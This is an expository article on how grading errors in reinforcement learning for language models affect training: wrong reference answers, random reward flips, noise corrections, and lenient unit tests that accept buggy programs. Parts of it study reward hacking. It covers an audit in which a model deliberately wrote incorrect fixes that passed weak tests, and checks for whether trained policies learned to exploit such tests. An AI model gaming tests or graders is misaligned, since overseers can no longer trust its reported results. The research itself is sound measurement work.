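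Flipping each reward at random with probability ε still shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε times its normal size, so a 30 percent flip rate leaves 40 percent of it. Wilson and colleagues also drew the flips separately for each response, which makes them resampled noise. The majority votes are a better test of isolated errors. In the same model, the votes gave 7.5 percent of responses the wrong reward, and the estimated cosine was 0.997.

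Errors that share a direction don't always cause this much damage. A learned reward model's errors were slightly more aligned with one another than the length-based flips were, yet the estimated cosine between its update and the correct one was 0.98. The damage also depends on the size of the errors and on whether they oppose the correct direction or lie to one side of it.

### Limits of the comparison

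These results describe individual updates, and two runs with nearly equivalent updates can still reach different final accuracies. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while training with correct references raised it to 84.5 percent. The accuracy of single answers differed less, rising by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with correct references. Part of the gap may be specific to voting, which rewards whatever answer the policy already gives most often.

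Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 problems, but this didn't clearly close the gap. After ten steps, majority-vote training still trailed by about 4 points, although the confidence interval included zero.

Small similarities between errors in successive updates could explain some of the difference. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct updates. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have with unrelated errors. Nine steps are too few to show what would happen over a long run.

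Majority votes, unlike stored answers, also change with the policy. To test whether this mattered, Wilson and colleagues graded responses from step 20 against the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These older answers were right on 33 percent of problems, compared with 35 percent for current votes. But the resulting update contained only 63 percent of the correct push, compared with 98 percent for current votes, and had somewhat more misdirection. A wrong answer in a dataset stays the same throughout training, so it may behave more like these older votes.

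The main comparison also leaves out problems on which no rollout was correct, because correct references produce no update there, although majority votes still do. When Wilson and colleagues included these problems, the misdirection in the first batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the correct update. The additional errors therefore made a single batch considerably noisier, but the estimated cosine between the expected updates was still 0.985, which suggests that these errors were also mostly unrelated.

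The training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model, with two random seeds for each reward. The measurements also used raw gradients. The Adam optimizer, which is common in this kind of training, rescales the change to each parameter and could give some directions more weight.

### The push that does not cancel

Errors on different problems can cancel, but the balloon problem's stored answer rewards the same error whenever a rollout answers 9. If the policy responds in much the same way each time, ten visits to the problem push it ten times as far as one visit, in nearly the same direction. Ten unrelated errors would push it only about three times as far. The policy is protected at first because the error's push is small compared with the rest of the batch, and because training on other problems usually improves its answer to this one too. But in Wilson and colleagues' first batch,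 18 percent of the problems with wrong majority answers got no such improvement from other problems.

Chatterjee's experiments with handwritten digits show how a network can eventually learn wrong labels in supervised learning. He shuffled the labels of 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the training images and trained a network on each set for about 170 epochs. Every network learned the correct labels first but eventually matched all of its training labels, including the wrong ones. Once a network had fitted the correctly labelled images, their gradients became small, and the mislabelled images supplied most of the remaining gradient.

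Something similar could happen with GRPO. When the policy always solves a problem, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the problem produces no update, so the updates from correctly graded problems weaken as the policy improves. The mistaken reward on the balloon problem remains while the policy still sometimes answers 9, but it disappears if the policy's reading improves enough that it never gives that answer.

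Chatterjee also tried to stop networks from fitting wrong labels. For each parameter, he limited the most extreme gradient values in a batch of 100 images, so that a few images could not determine the change. When he limited at least the two highest and two lowest values, training accuracy no longer rose above the share of labels that were correct. Evidently, the networks had fitted the wrong labels through changes that only a few images supported. Ordinary GRPO does not limit the influence of a single problem in this way, so its protection against a wrong answer weakens when training returns to the same problem many times.

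## What scattered mistakes cost in accuracy

Unrelated grading mistakes don't push the policy in a common direction, but they still make training less effective. A problem with a wrong reference answer usually teaches the policy nothing, and a reward flipped by chance partly undoes the effect of a correct one. Measured drops in accuracy range from a fraction of a point to more than 50 points, depending on the share of grades that are wrong, the model, and whether the same mistake is repeated each time a problem comes up.

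### How much of the signal survives

Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of f and a false-negative rate of g. A correct response then earns 1 − g on average and an incorrect one earns f. The policy learns from the difference between the two:

J = (1 − g) − f = 1 − f − g

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that grades at random has a J of 0. If the grader rewards incorrect responses more often than correct ones, J is negative.

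If a grader has a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent, correct responses earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7. When half of the policy's responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.45. Correct responses then average 0.35 above the mean and incorrect ones 0.35 below. With a perfect grader, both distances would be 0.5, so the imperfect grader leaves 70 percent of the signal. If a grader flips rewards in both directions with the same probability ε, J equals 1 − 2ε, and the random flips multiply the expected update by this same factor.

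GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and grading mistakes change that too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the retained share becomes J multiplied by the standard deviation of the correct rewards and divided by that of the observed ones. With the same two error rates, this gives:

| Share of responses that are correct | Signal retained, GRPO | Signal retained, Dr. GRPO |
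|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 70% |
| 10% | 56% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 47% | 70% |
| 98% | 24% | 70% |

The loss is greatest on problems that the policy almost never or almost always solves. If the policy solves a problem 2 percent of the time, 1,000 responses contain 20 correct and 980 incorrect ones. The grader accepts 16 of the correct responses and 98 of the incorrect ones, so about 86 percent of the rewards go to wrong answers.

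In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used J to predict the course of training. When J is above 0, mistakes slow learning, but the policy still moves toward correct responses. At 0 it makes no progress, and below 0 incorrect responses come to dominate. If the speed of learning is proportional to J, a run with a J of 0.7 needs about 1.4 times as many steps as one with perfect rewards, and one with a J of 0.2 needs five times as many. When training stops after a fixed number of steps, slower learning means lower accuracy.

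The prediction relies on the strong assumptions that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct, and that it is the same for every problem and throughout training. Rad and colleagues also model only the average course of training, which leaves out the random variation that small groups of rollouts produce.

El Mansouri and colleagues reach a different conclusion about final accuracy. Their analysis includes the penalty that many trainers impose on a policy for drifting from its starting point. Grading mistakes weaken the reward signal but not this penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy, however long training continues. The drop in accuracy is larger when the penalty has more weight. For a problem that the model solves 30 percent of the time before training, and a grader with the error rates above, their formula gives a final success rate of about 64 percent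 when the weight is 1 and more than 99 percent when it is 0.04. With perfect rewards, it gives nearly 100 percent in both cases.

Isolated errors strongly violate the assumption of equal error rates. On a problem with a wrong reference answer, the grader rejects every correct response, so the false-negative rate is 100 percent and J equals minus the false-positive rate. If no response matches the reference, J is 0. If half of the policy's incorrect answers to the balloon problem are 9, J on that problem is −0.5.

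Suppose 10 percent of a dataset's problems are like this and the grader is perfect on the rest. The policy then gets a reversed signal on that 10 percent and the full signal on everything else. The average J is 0.85, the same as for a grader that slows learning slightly on every problem. Training on the good problems may outweigh the reversed signal, as it mostly did in Wilson and colleagues' measurements, but the average alone isn't enough to predict whether it will.

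### Experiments with random flips

The most encouraging results come from experiments that assign mistakes at random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions at a time, so that correct responses earned 0 and incorrect ones 1. With 40 percent of questions flipped, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.02 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 percent with accurate rewards, a loss of less than 4 points at a J of 0.2. Zhu and Kang classify this noise as stochastic, unlike the repeated verdicts of a rule-based grader, so it is best read as redrawn noise. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of questions flipped.

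Gains in Qwen models are weak evidence that noise does no harm. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when every label was supposedly wrong. The researchers suggest that training brought out reasoning patterns the models had already learned in pretraining. A Qwen model could therefore do well in a noisy mathematics run for reasons that have little to do with the correct signal left in the labels.

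Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested noise on programming instead. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, sampling 16 programs per problem, and scored it on 90 other problems without noise. Each time a problem came up in training, they inverted every test result for all 16 programs with a set probability. The score, essentially the average share of tests passed, was 0.487 before training and averaged 0.890 late in training with accurate rewards.

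| Groups inverted | J | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With up to 20 percent of groups inverted, accuracy falls by less than one point on average, although the intervals include losses of 3 or 4 points. The pattern up to 40 percent is consistent with slower learning. If learning speed is proportional to J, 260 steps with 40 percent of groups inverted produce about as much learning as 52 steps with accurate rewards. Such a run would still be improving when the others had nearly stopped.

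The result at 50 percent fits less well with Rad and colleagues' prediction of no progress when J is 0. The average score ended at 0.355, below that of the untrained model, and the four runs differed very widely. Plesner and colleagues also left one part of the reward accurate, a small penalty for responses without a code block, so even these runs had some reliable signal.

The same training setup redraws the noise each time a problem is visited, which makes the noise look milder than fixed errors would. At 48 problems per step, 260 steps give about 33 visits to each problem. With 20 percent of groups inverted, the policy gets a reversed signal on about 7 visits to a typical problem and a correct one on the other 26. A wrong reference answer would give the wrong signal on all 33. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots in a grader.

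### Whole groups and single responses

The same error rate can do different amounts of damage, depending on how the mistakes fall within a group. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns at a flip rate of 10 percent:

| What a single draw flips | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accurate rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
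| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flips drawn separately for each response lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, while flips shared by the whole group lowered it by at most 1.5. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the algebra gives a reason to expect them. Inverting a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size, so at a flip rate of 10 percent, each advantage averages 80 percent of its original value over many draws. Flipping one response changes how it compares with the others, and also changes the group's mean and standard deviation.

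The difference is clearest on a problem the policy has already mastered. If all 16 programs are correct, inverting the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, so the update is still zero. If the grader instead flips each reward independently with a probability of 10 percent, at least one of the 16 programs loses its reward about 81 percent of the time. When exactly one does, that correct program gets an advantage of −3.87. Problems that would have contributed nothing now produce large updates in random directions. J describes only the average signal, so it doesn't capture this randomness.

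A wrong reference answer is closer to the group pattern, since it treats all correct responses to a problem alike. Plesner and colleagues also ran a version that applied false negatives or false positives to whole groups, with a separate random draw for each type of error. When only one type occurred, every program in the group got the same test reward, just as when no rollout matches a wrong reference or a weak test suite accepts everything. With false negatives in 50 percent of groups and false positives in 5 percent, about half of the groups lost their signal. The best score was still 0.896, compared with an average best of 0.900 for accurate rewards. This was a single run, and the policy could still learn from each problem on other visits to it, but the result suggests that erasing a signal does much less harm than reversing it.

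Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether each program would pass. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of the run. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, it peaked at 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct programs. But a judge's mistakes depend on the program's content, so the policy may learn to write programs that the judge wrongly accepts. They did only one run with each judge, and the experiment doesn't show which property of the weaker judge caused the lower scores.

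### How much the loss varies between models

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses when noise was drawn separately for each response, so that grading mistakes were not tied to a problem or shared across a group. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. The table shows how many points the models lost compared with a run on accurate rewards.

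| Model and dataset | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 5.6 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | – | 9.2 | – | 14.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | – | 1.8 | – | 0.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | – | 12.8 | – | 27.4 | – |

In four of the five models, a lower J goes with a larger loss, as the theory predicts. But J predicts the size of the loss poorly. At a J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The results have no uncertainty intervals, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

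The losses at a J of 0.8 are close to the 2 to 5 points that Plesner and colleagues measured with per-response flips at the same J. The two papers therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because the very small losses came from flipping whole groups.

Results from Llama models can be hard to attribute to noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment, but in Plesner and colleagues' programming runs its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 even with accurate rewards. With rewards inverted in 10 percent of groups, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. Some models are unstable under this kind of training even without noise, so a collapse in a noisy run needs to be compared with the same model's performance in a noise-free run.

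### Labels that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang raise the strongest objection to the idea that scattered mistakes do little harm to accuracy. They attached wrong answers to particular problems and kept them for the whole run, as happens with real errors in a dataset. They also argue that earlier work underestimated the damage because many of the labels it treated as wrong were correct.

These labels came from Shao and colleagues' dataset of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original reference listed only one. In other cases the checker had missed that two expressions were equal. Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set with two language models and excluded 16.4 percent of the labels, mostly because the answers were correct. The checking models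 may have excluded a few labels by mistake, but that only made the dataset smaller. Zhu and Kang found no errors by the judging model in a final sample of 100 decisions.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs with 10 percent of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by 1.5 points compared with training on correct labels. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, reaching 9.8 points when all were wrong. On MATH-500 alone, the drop with all labels wrong was about 9 points. None of the shares of wrong labels tested was small enough to be harmless.

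Part of this loss arose because the model had no correct labels to learn from, while the comparison model did. Zhu and Kang also trained a model that they rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, whatever the answer was. The model trained on wrong labels did about as well as that model on some tests and up to 5.6 points worse on others. This smaller difference is a better estimate of the harm the wrong labels did.

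The wrong labels do seem to have caused some harm. When the models had several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Its average accuracy peaked after about 200 steps, or one pass through the data, and fell during the second and third passes.

A second experiment used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers. Zhu and Kang stopped training after two epochs because early tests had collapsed, but the resulting models still scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one.

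Real annotation errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 training problems from BIRD, a dataset for Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. They checked each problem by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62 percent. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and the corrected versions for ten epochs. Training on the original versions led to accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a test set in which others had already corrected 32 percent of the problems. Wrong references are therefore common in at least this dataset.

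None of these experiments includes a run that leaves out the mislabeled problems and trains on the rest, so we can't tell whether the wrong labels harmed the model or only deprived it of useful practice. If a model trained on only the 228 correctly labeled BIRD problems also fell 6 to 12 points short, the lost practice would explain the whole loss. If it did better than the model trained on all 600, the wrong labels would have done harm.

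### Are a model's own errors scattered?

The wrong labels in the main experiment were answers that the same model had given before training, and a model's mistakes are likely to have common causes. If the model tends to drop a case in counting problems or stop reasoning too early, that habit produced many of the labels, and training on them rewards the habit on all of those problems. That makes the labels shared-feature errors rather than isolated ones.

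Zhu and Kang's measurements support at least part of this reply. The policy earned a 149 percent higher average reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones, so its answers often matched the wrong labels. They would seldom have matched arbitrary wrong answers. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop" in which training strengthens errors the model already favored.

Response length is a possible sign of a shared habit. On problems from AIME, a competition for school students, the model trained on correct labels wrote 1,343 tokens on average and the model trained on wrong labels wrote 932. With only 10 percent of labels wrong, responses were 76 tokens shorter than with correct labels. The problems were held out of training, so memorization doesn't explain the difference. But because the comparison is with the model trained on correct labels, the difference may only mean that training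 on wrong labels didn't teach longer reasoning.

There is also evidence against the reply. The majority votes that Wilson and colleagues studied were also a model's own answers, and the errors they caused pointed in almost unrelated directions. But those measurements covered 26 steps of training with another model, and the votes changed as the policy did. Zhu and Kang trained for about 600 steps on labels that never changed. A weak similarity between errors could matter much more over such a long run, but they didn't measure how similar the errors were.

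Training on the random integers made the model much worse, which is harder to explain. The integers came from no model and followed no pattern of mistakes. If a policy's answers are unrelated to them, at least one of 16 rollouts will match a given integer about 1.6 percent of the time at most. Nearly all groups should then produce no update, and the model should have stayed close to where it started.

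The few accidental matches may have had too much influence. With 64 problems in a batch and a matching rate of 1.6 percent, only about one problem per step would produce an update from its rewards, and no correctly graded problems would counteract it. The rescaling in an optimizer such as Adam can turn such sparse signals into large changes, and these runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Alternatively, the integers may in fact have shared a feature, since every rewarded answer was a whole number between 1 and 1,000. A policy could get more reward by guessing small whole numbers instead of solving the problem. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

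Both explanations depend on every label being wrong, so the collapse is weak evidence of what happens when only a few percent are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* found that training still worked well with 60 percent of answers shifted at random, when hundreds of correct answers remained to counter the errors.

The Text2SQL results also remain partly unexplained. People made those errors, so they can't have come from the models' own habits. But annotators have habits too, and they may have misread the same column name or left out the same condition in many queries. Zhu and Kang compared only accuracy, so we don't know whether the trained models repeated such errors on new questions. The experiment also made ten passes through 600 problems with 62 percent of the labels wrong, which is very different from having a few isolated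 mistakes in a large dataset.

### Why corrections for average error rates fall short

If mistakes shrink the signal by a known factor, it seems possible to scale it up again. Cai and colleagues proposed two ways of doing this. Their backward correction replaces each observed reward r with

(r − f) / (1 − f − g)

With a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. A correct response is accepted 80 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. An incorrect response is accepted 10 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages match the true rewards of 1 and 0, although no individual corrected reward does.

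The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, but GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update. El Mansouri and colleagues still subtract the group mean, but divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without grading mistakes.

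Both papers report that correction helps when the noise fits its assumptions. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with a J of 0.5, correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9 to 70.6 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for accurate rewards. Correction recovered less of the loss at high error rates. At a J of 0.3, it raised Qwen3-4B from 24.9 to 31.6 percent, still more than 20 points below the result with accurate rewards. At a J of 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B scored higher with corrected noisy rewards (71.0 percent) than with accurate ones (65.7 percent). El Mansouri and colleagues attribute this to regularization, but it may also mean that single runs vary by several points.

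For Dr. GRPO, the correction divides by J, which multiplies every advantage by the same number (1.43 when J is 0.7), whether the label is right or wrong. That is useful when every problem has lost 30 percent of its signal. With wrong reference answers, most problems have lost nothing, and a few have a signal of zero or the wrong sign. Multiplying by 1.43 enlarges both the good updates and the reversed ones, and leaves the zeros at zero.

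Cai and colleagues' forward correction has the same weakness. It uses only the false-negative rate g, giving each accepted response a weight of g and each rejected one a weight of g − 1. Suppose half of the reference answers are wrong, so that g is about 0.5 over the whole dataset. On the balloon problem, every 9 is then accepted and gets +0.5, and every 6 is rejected and gets −0.5. The right weights would have the opposite signs, but finding them requires knowing that this reference is wrong. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas leave some bias when error rates differ between problems.

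Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction with 50 percent wrong labels and gave it the true noise rate. Neither it nor four other variants of the algorithm did better than plain GRPO, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. On the Text2SQL data, where they set the rate to 62 percent, the corrected models remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

The comparison may not be a fair test of the correction. Zhu and Kang state that all their mathematics runs used GRPO's advantage formula. If they applied the correction to the rewards before computing advantages, the formula's normalization would have cancelled it, and the algebra alone would explain the near-identical results. The argument about signs doesn't depend on this experiment.

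Cai and colleagues also tested consistent errors, and both corrections worked in that test. They set the false-negative rate at 5 percent for some answer formats and 45 percent for others, with a false-positive rate of 20 percent throughout. They used a hash of the problem's reference answer and the response's text to decide whether to flip each reward, so the same response always got the same reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 percent on six benchmarks before training and 17.6 percent after training on these rewards without correction. It reached 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward correction.

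These fixed errors differ from a wrong reference because the hash changes whenever the wording of a response changes, so two correct solutions to the same problem can get different rewards. J was 0.75 for the easy formats and 0.35 for the difficult ones, so correct responses still earned more than incorrect ones on average. Scaling up a weak signal helps when the signal favors correct responses, as it did here. The corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's usual normalization, which may account for some of the improvement.

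## A direct test with faulty unit tests

Most of the experiments so far used mistakes that researchers introduced on purpose, by flipping rewards or replacing reference answers. Weak unit tests produce mistakes naturally, and these mistakes stay with one problem because the tests accept the same buggy program each time the problem comes up in training. Zhang trained small language models with the weak tests that came with a dataset, then with a much larger set of tests for the same tasks. Training with the weak tests produced considerably more reward, but the models ended up about equally good at programming.

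### How common lenient tests are

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A language model wrote deliberately incorrect fixes, and Rajan ran them against each task's tests. At least one incorrect fix passed on 14 of 49 tasks (about 29 percent). On nine of those tasks, a fix passed in the first round. On the other five, one passed only after the model had seen logs of its failed attempts. In R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training, the model made one attempt per task, and its incorrect fix passed on 4 of 16. Both samples are small, and the SWE-bench tasks came from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

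The audit measured how many test suites a determined attacker can fool, not how often a policy writes wrong programs that pass. Rajan therefore compared the published results of 134 model submissions. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, pass rates averaged 14 points higher on the 14 lenient tasks than on the others. Wrong fixes that passed probably account for some of this gap. But all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so a few unusually easy tasks among the 14 would widen the gap for nearly every model.

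Rajan also cites a higher figure from OpenAI, which found flawed tests in 59.4 percent of the failed tasks it audited. That audit was mainly about tests that reject correct solutions, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often tests accept incorrect ones.

In competitive programming, the share of accepted programs that are wrong can be much larger. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checked several test suites against programs whose correctness was known from official tests or judging sites. Among programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model, only 61 percent of those that passed the tests in TACO, a large training collection, were correct. The figure was 18 percent on the hardest problems, for which a weak model writes few correct programs.

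### Two sets of tests for the same tasks

Rajan measured test suites but didn't train a model on them, and suggested comparing repaired and unrepaired tasks at equal compute. Zhang ran a close version of that experiment on 250 tasks from MBPP, the collection of short Python problems that includes the faulty task 806. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward by passing the task's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, random seeds and compute.

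Zhang used GRPO with eight rollouts per group and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each run lasted 400 steps, with five seeds for each set of tests. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

The evaluation used 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a separate collection of Python problems. Zhang always scored these with the extra tests. If anything, this favors the models trained with extra tests, because their training rewarded what the evaluation measured.

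Before collecting the results, Zhang registered the main comparison and set a margin of 1.5 points. If the data ruled out a loss that large, the original tests would count as doing no important harm. Zhang describes the later analysis of how the policy changed as exploratory.

The reward counts imply about 6,400 rollouts per run, or two groups per step and 3.2 visits to each task. A check before training found signs of lenient tests on 77 of the 250 tasks, so each run visited these tasks about 250 times in total. A general habit of writing programs with a certain kind of bug therefore had many chances to form, while a wrong program for one task had only about three.

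Each step used only two groups, so a mistaken reward also made up a large part of that step's update. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own gradient matters more in small batches. If training on other tasks protected against these mistakes, it had to do so mostly in later steps.

### More reward, similar accuracy

In the Qwen runs, about 58.8 percent of training rollouts earned reward under the original tests and about 50.4 percent under the extra tests, a difference of 8.37 points. On the held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 90 percent interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, half the registered margin. Six ways of calculating that bound gave values from 0.70 to 1.07.

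The bound is less reassuring given that training improved held-out accuracy by only about 2 points. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment rules out a large drop in accuracy, but it can't show that the weak tests did no harm.

The overall comparison also stayed within the margin for the other two models, although Llama's intervals on the MBPP tasks alone extended beyond it.

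Zhang gives several percentages for the false positives in the Qwen runs, and they are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8.37 points | The gap between the shares of training rollouts that the two sets of tests rewarded |
| 8.82% | False positives as a share of all 32,000 rollouts in the runs with the original tests |
| About 15% | False positives as a share of the rewarded rollouts in those runs |
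| 47.57% | The share of the false positives that contained genuinely wrong code |
| 11.9% | Among groups with at least one passing program, the share in which every passing program was a false positive |

One passage of the paper describes the 8.82 percent as a share of rewarded rollouts, but the counts match all rollouts.

### How many false positives were real bugs

In these figures, a false positive is any program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. Some of these programs are correct and fail only because the extra tests also contain mistakes, as in task 806. Task 267 requires a whole number as input, but three of its extra tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash programs written for whole numbers. Task 771 is to check whether the brackets in an expression are balanced. One extra test uses an empty string, and the task description doesn't specify whether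 that counts as balanced.

Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules and found genuinely wrong code in 1,342 of them, or 47.57 percent. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 percent, because many of the false positives came from the same few tasks. The share was 45.37 percent for DeepSeek and 62.78 percent for Llama, but Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly.

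Deciding which programs were really wrong was difficult. In an early check of 24 samples, 8 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. In a second check, evidence overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Zhang then switched from samples to the full set and revised the rules several times. Each revision could only lower the number of programs judged wrong, and their share fell from 68.84 to 47.57 percent.

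By these counts, programs that were actually wrong made up about 7 percent of the rewarded rollouts, or 4.2 percent of all rollouts. The remaining false positives, 4.6 percent of all rollouts, included correct programs that the extra tests would have rejected. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect graders. The extra tests may have done some harm too, which could have made the gap in held-out accuracy smaller than it would be against a perfect grader.

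### Selection, not learning

A lenient test does the least harm when correct programs pass along with incorrect ones, because both then get the same advantage. But in some groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive. This happened in 11.9 percent of such groups for Qwen, 13.7 percent for DeepSeek and 13.9 percent for Llama, and in those groups all the positive advantage went to false positives.

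Uniform rewards can't explain why the faulty tests did so little harm. On tasks where every passing program in the check before training had been a false positive, 76.8 percent of the groups in training still had mixed rewards and so produced an update. Only 14.9 percent of those mixed groups contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8 percent of mixed groups on tasks without a measured problem.

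If the policy had been learning to exploit the weak tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of its rewarded rollouts. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share stayed flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. Groups in which only false positives passed didn't become more common either.

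The policy also didn't settle on particular wrong programs. On the task with the largest recurring group of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang had confirmed as wrong differed from one another. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none in any of the three model families.

To check whether the models made these mistakes before training, Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent false positives. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the untrained models' programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' on 9 of the 11 tasks. Other ways of pooling the samples gave 7 and 10. One of the two exceptions was task 639, where an increase is hardly evidence that the policy learned a mistake, because Zhang had blamed the extra tests and accepted the "wrong" output as a reasonable reading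 of the task.

Zhang describes the process as selection rather than learning. The untrained model already writes certain buggy programs, and the weak tests accept them. Training doesn't noticeably increase those bugs' share of passing programs or lead the policy to produce new ones.

The comparison with untrained models covers only programs that had already passed the original tests. It shows that this type of mistake existed before training, and on three of the 11 tasks, every such program gave the same wrong output before and after training. But it gives little evidence of whether the mistake became more frequent. The evidence about frequency is that the share of false positives stayed flat. A more sensitive check on the DeepSeek and Llama models also found no clear sign that training had raised the probability of false positives more than it raised the probability of correct programs of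 similar length.

Zhang's data don't establish why the push toward wrong programs didn't accumulate. The wrong programs may have differed too much to reinforce one another, or about three visits per task may have been too few.

Weak tests on different tasks might still share a flaw, because a suite of three tests often leaves out unusual inputs. A policy could then earn rewards on many tasks without handling those inputs. If it learned to ignore them, its scores should suffer most on held-out tasks where the untrained model's programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 47 such tasks, the Qwen models trained with the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than those trained with the extra tests. On the other 81 MBPP tasks, the two groups scored almost the same.

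That result is only weak evidence of a learned habit. Zhang divided the tasks after seeing the data, and five tasks accounted for 60 percent of the gap. With DeepSeek, the gap was 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three new seeds for each set of tests, which doubled the visits to each task to about 6.4. The share of groups in which only false positives passed still didn't grow, but this result is informative only for DeepSeek. With Llama, the experiment had a roughly 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points over the full run. Even 6.4 visits may be too few for a policy to memorize a wrong program.

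### Finding weak tests before training

Zhang also tested whether a simple audit could predict which tasks would produce false positives. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran them against both sets of tests. Zhang defined a task's leakiness as the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. For example, if 10 of the 16 programs passed the original tests and 4 of those 10 failed the extra tests, the leakiness was 40 percent.

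Across 216 tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that went to false positives during Qwen's training, and 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged for Qwen, false positives made up 45.9 percent of rewarded rollouts, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173.

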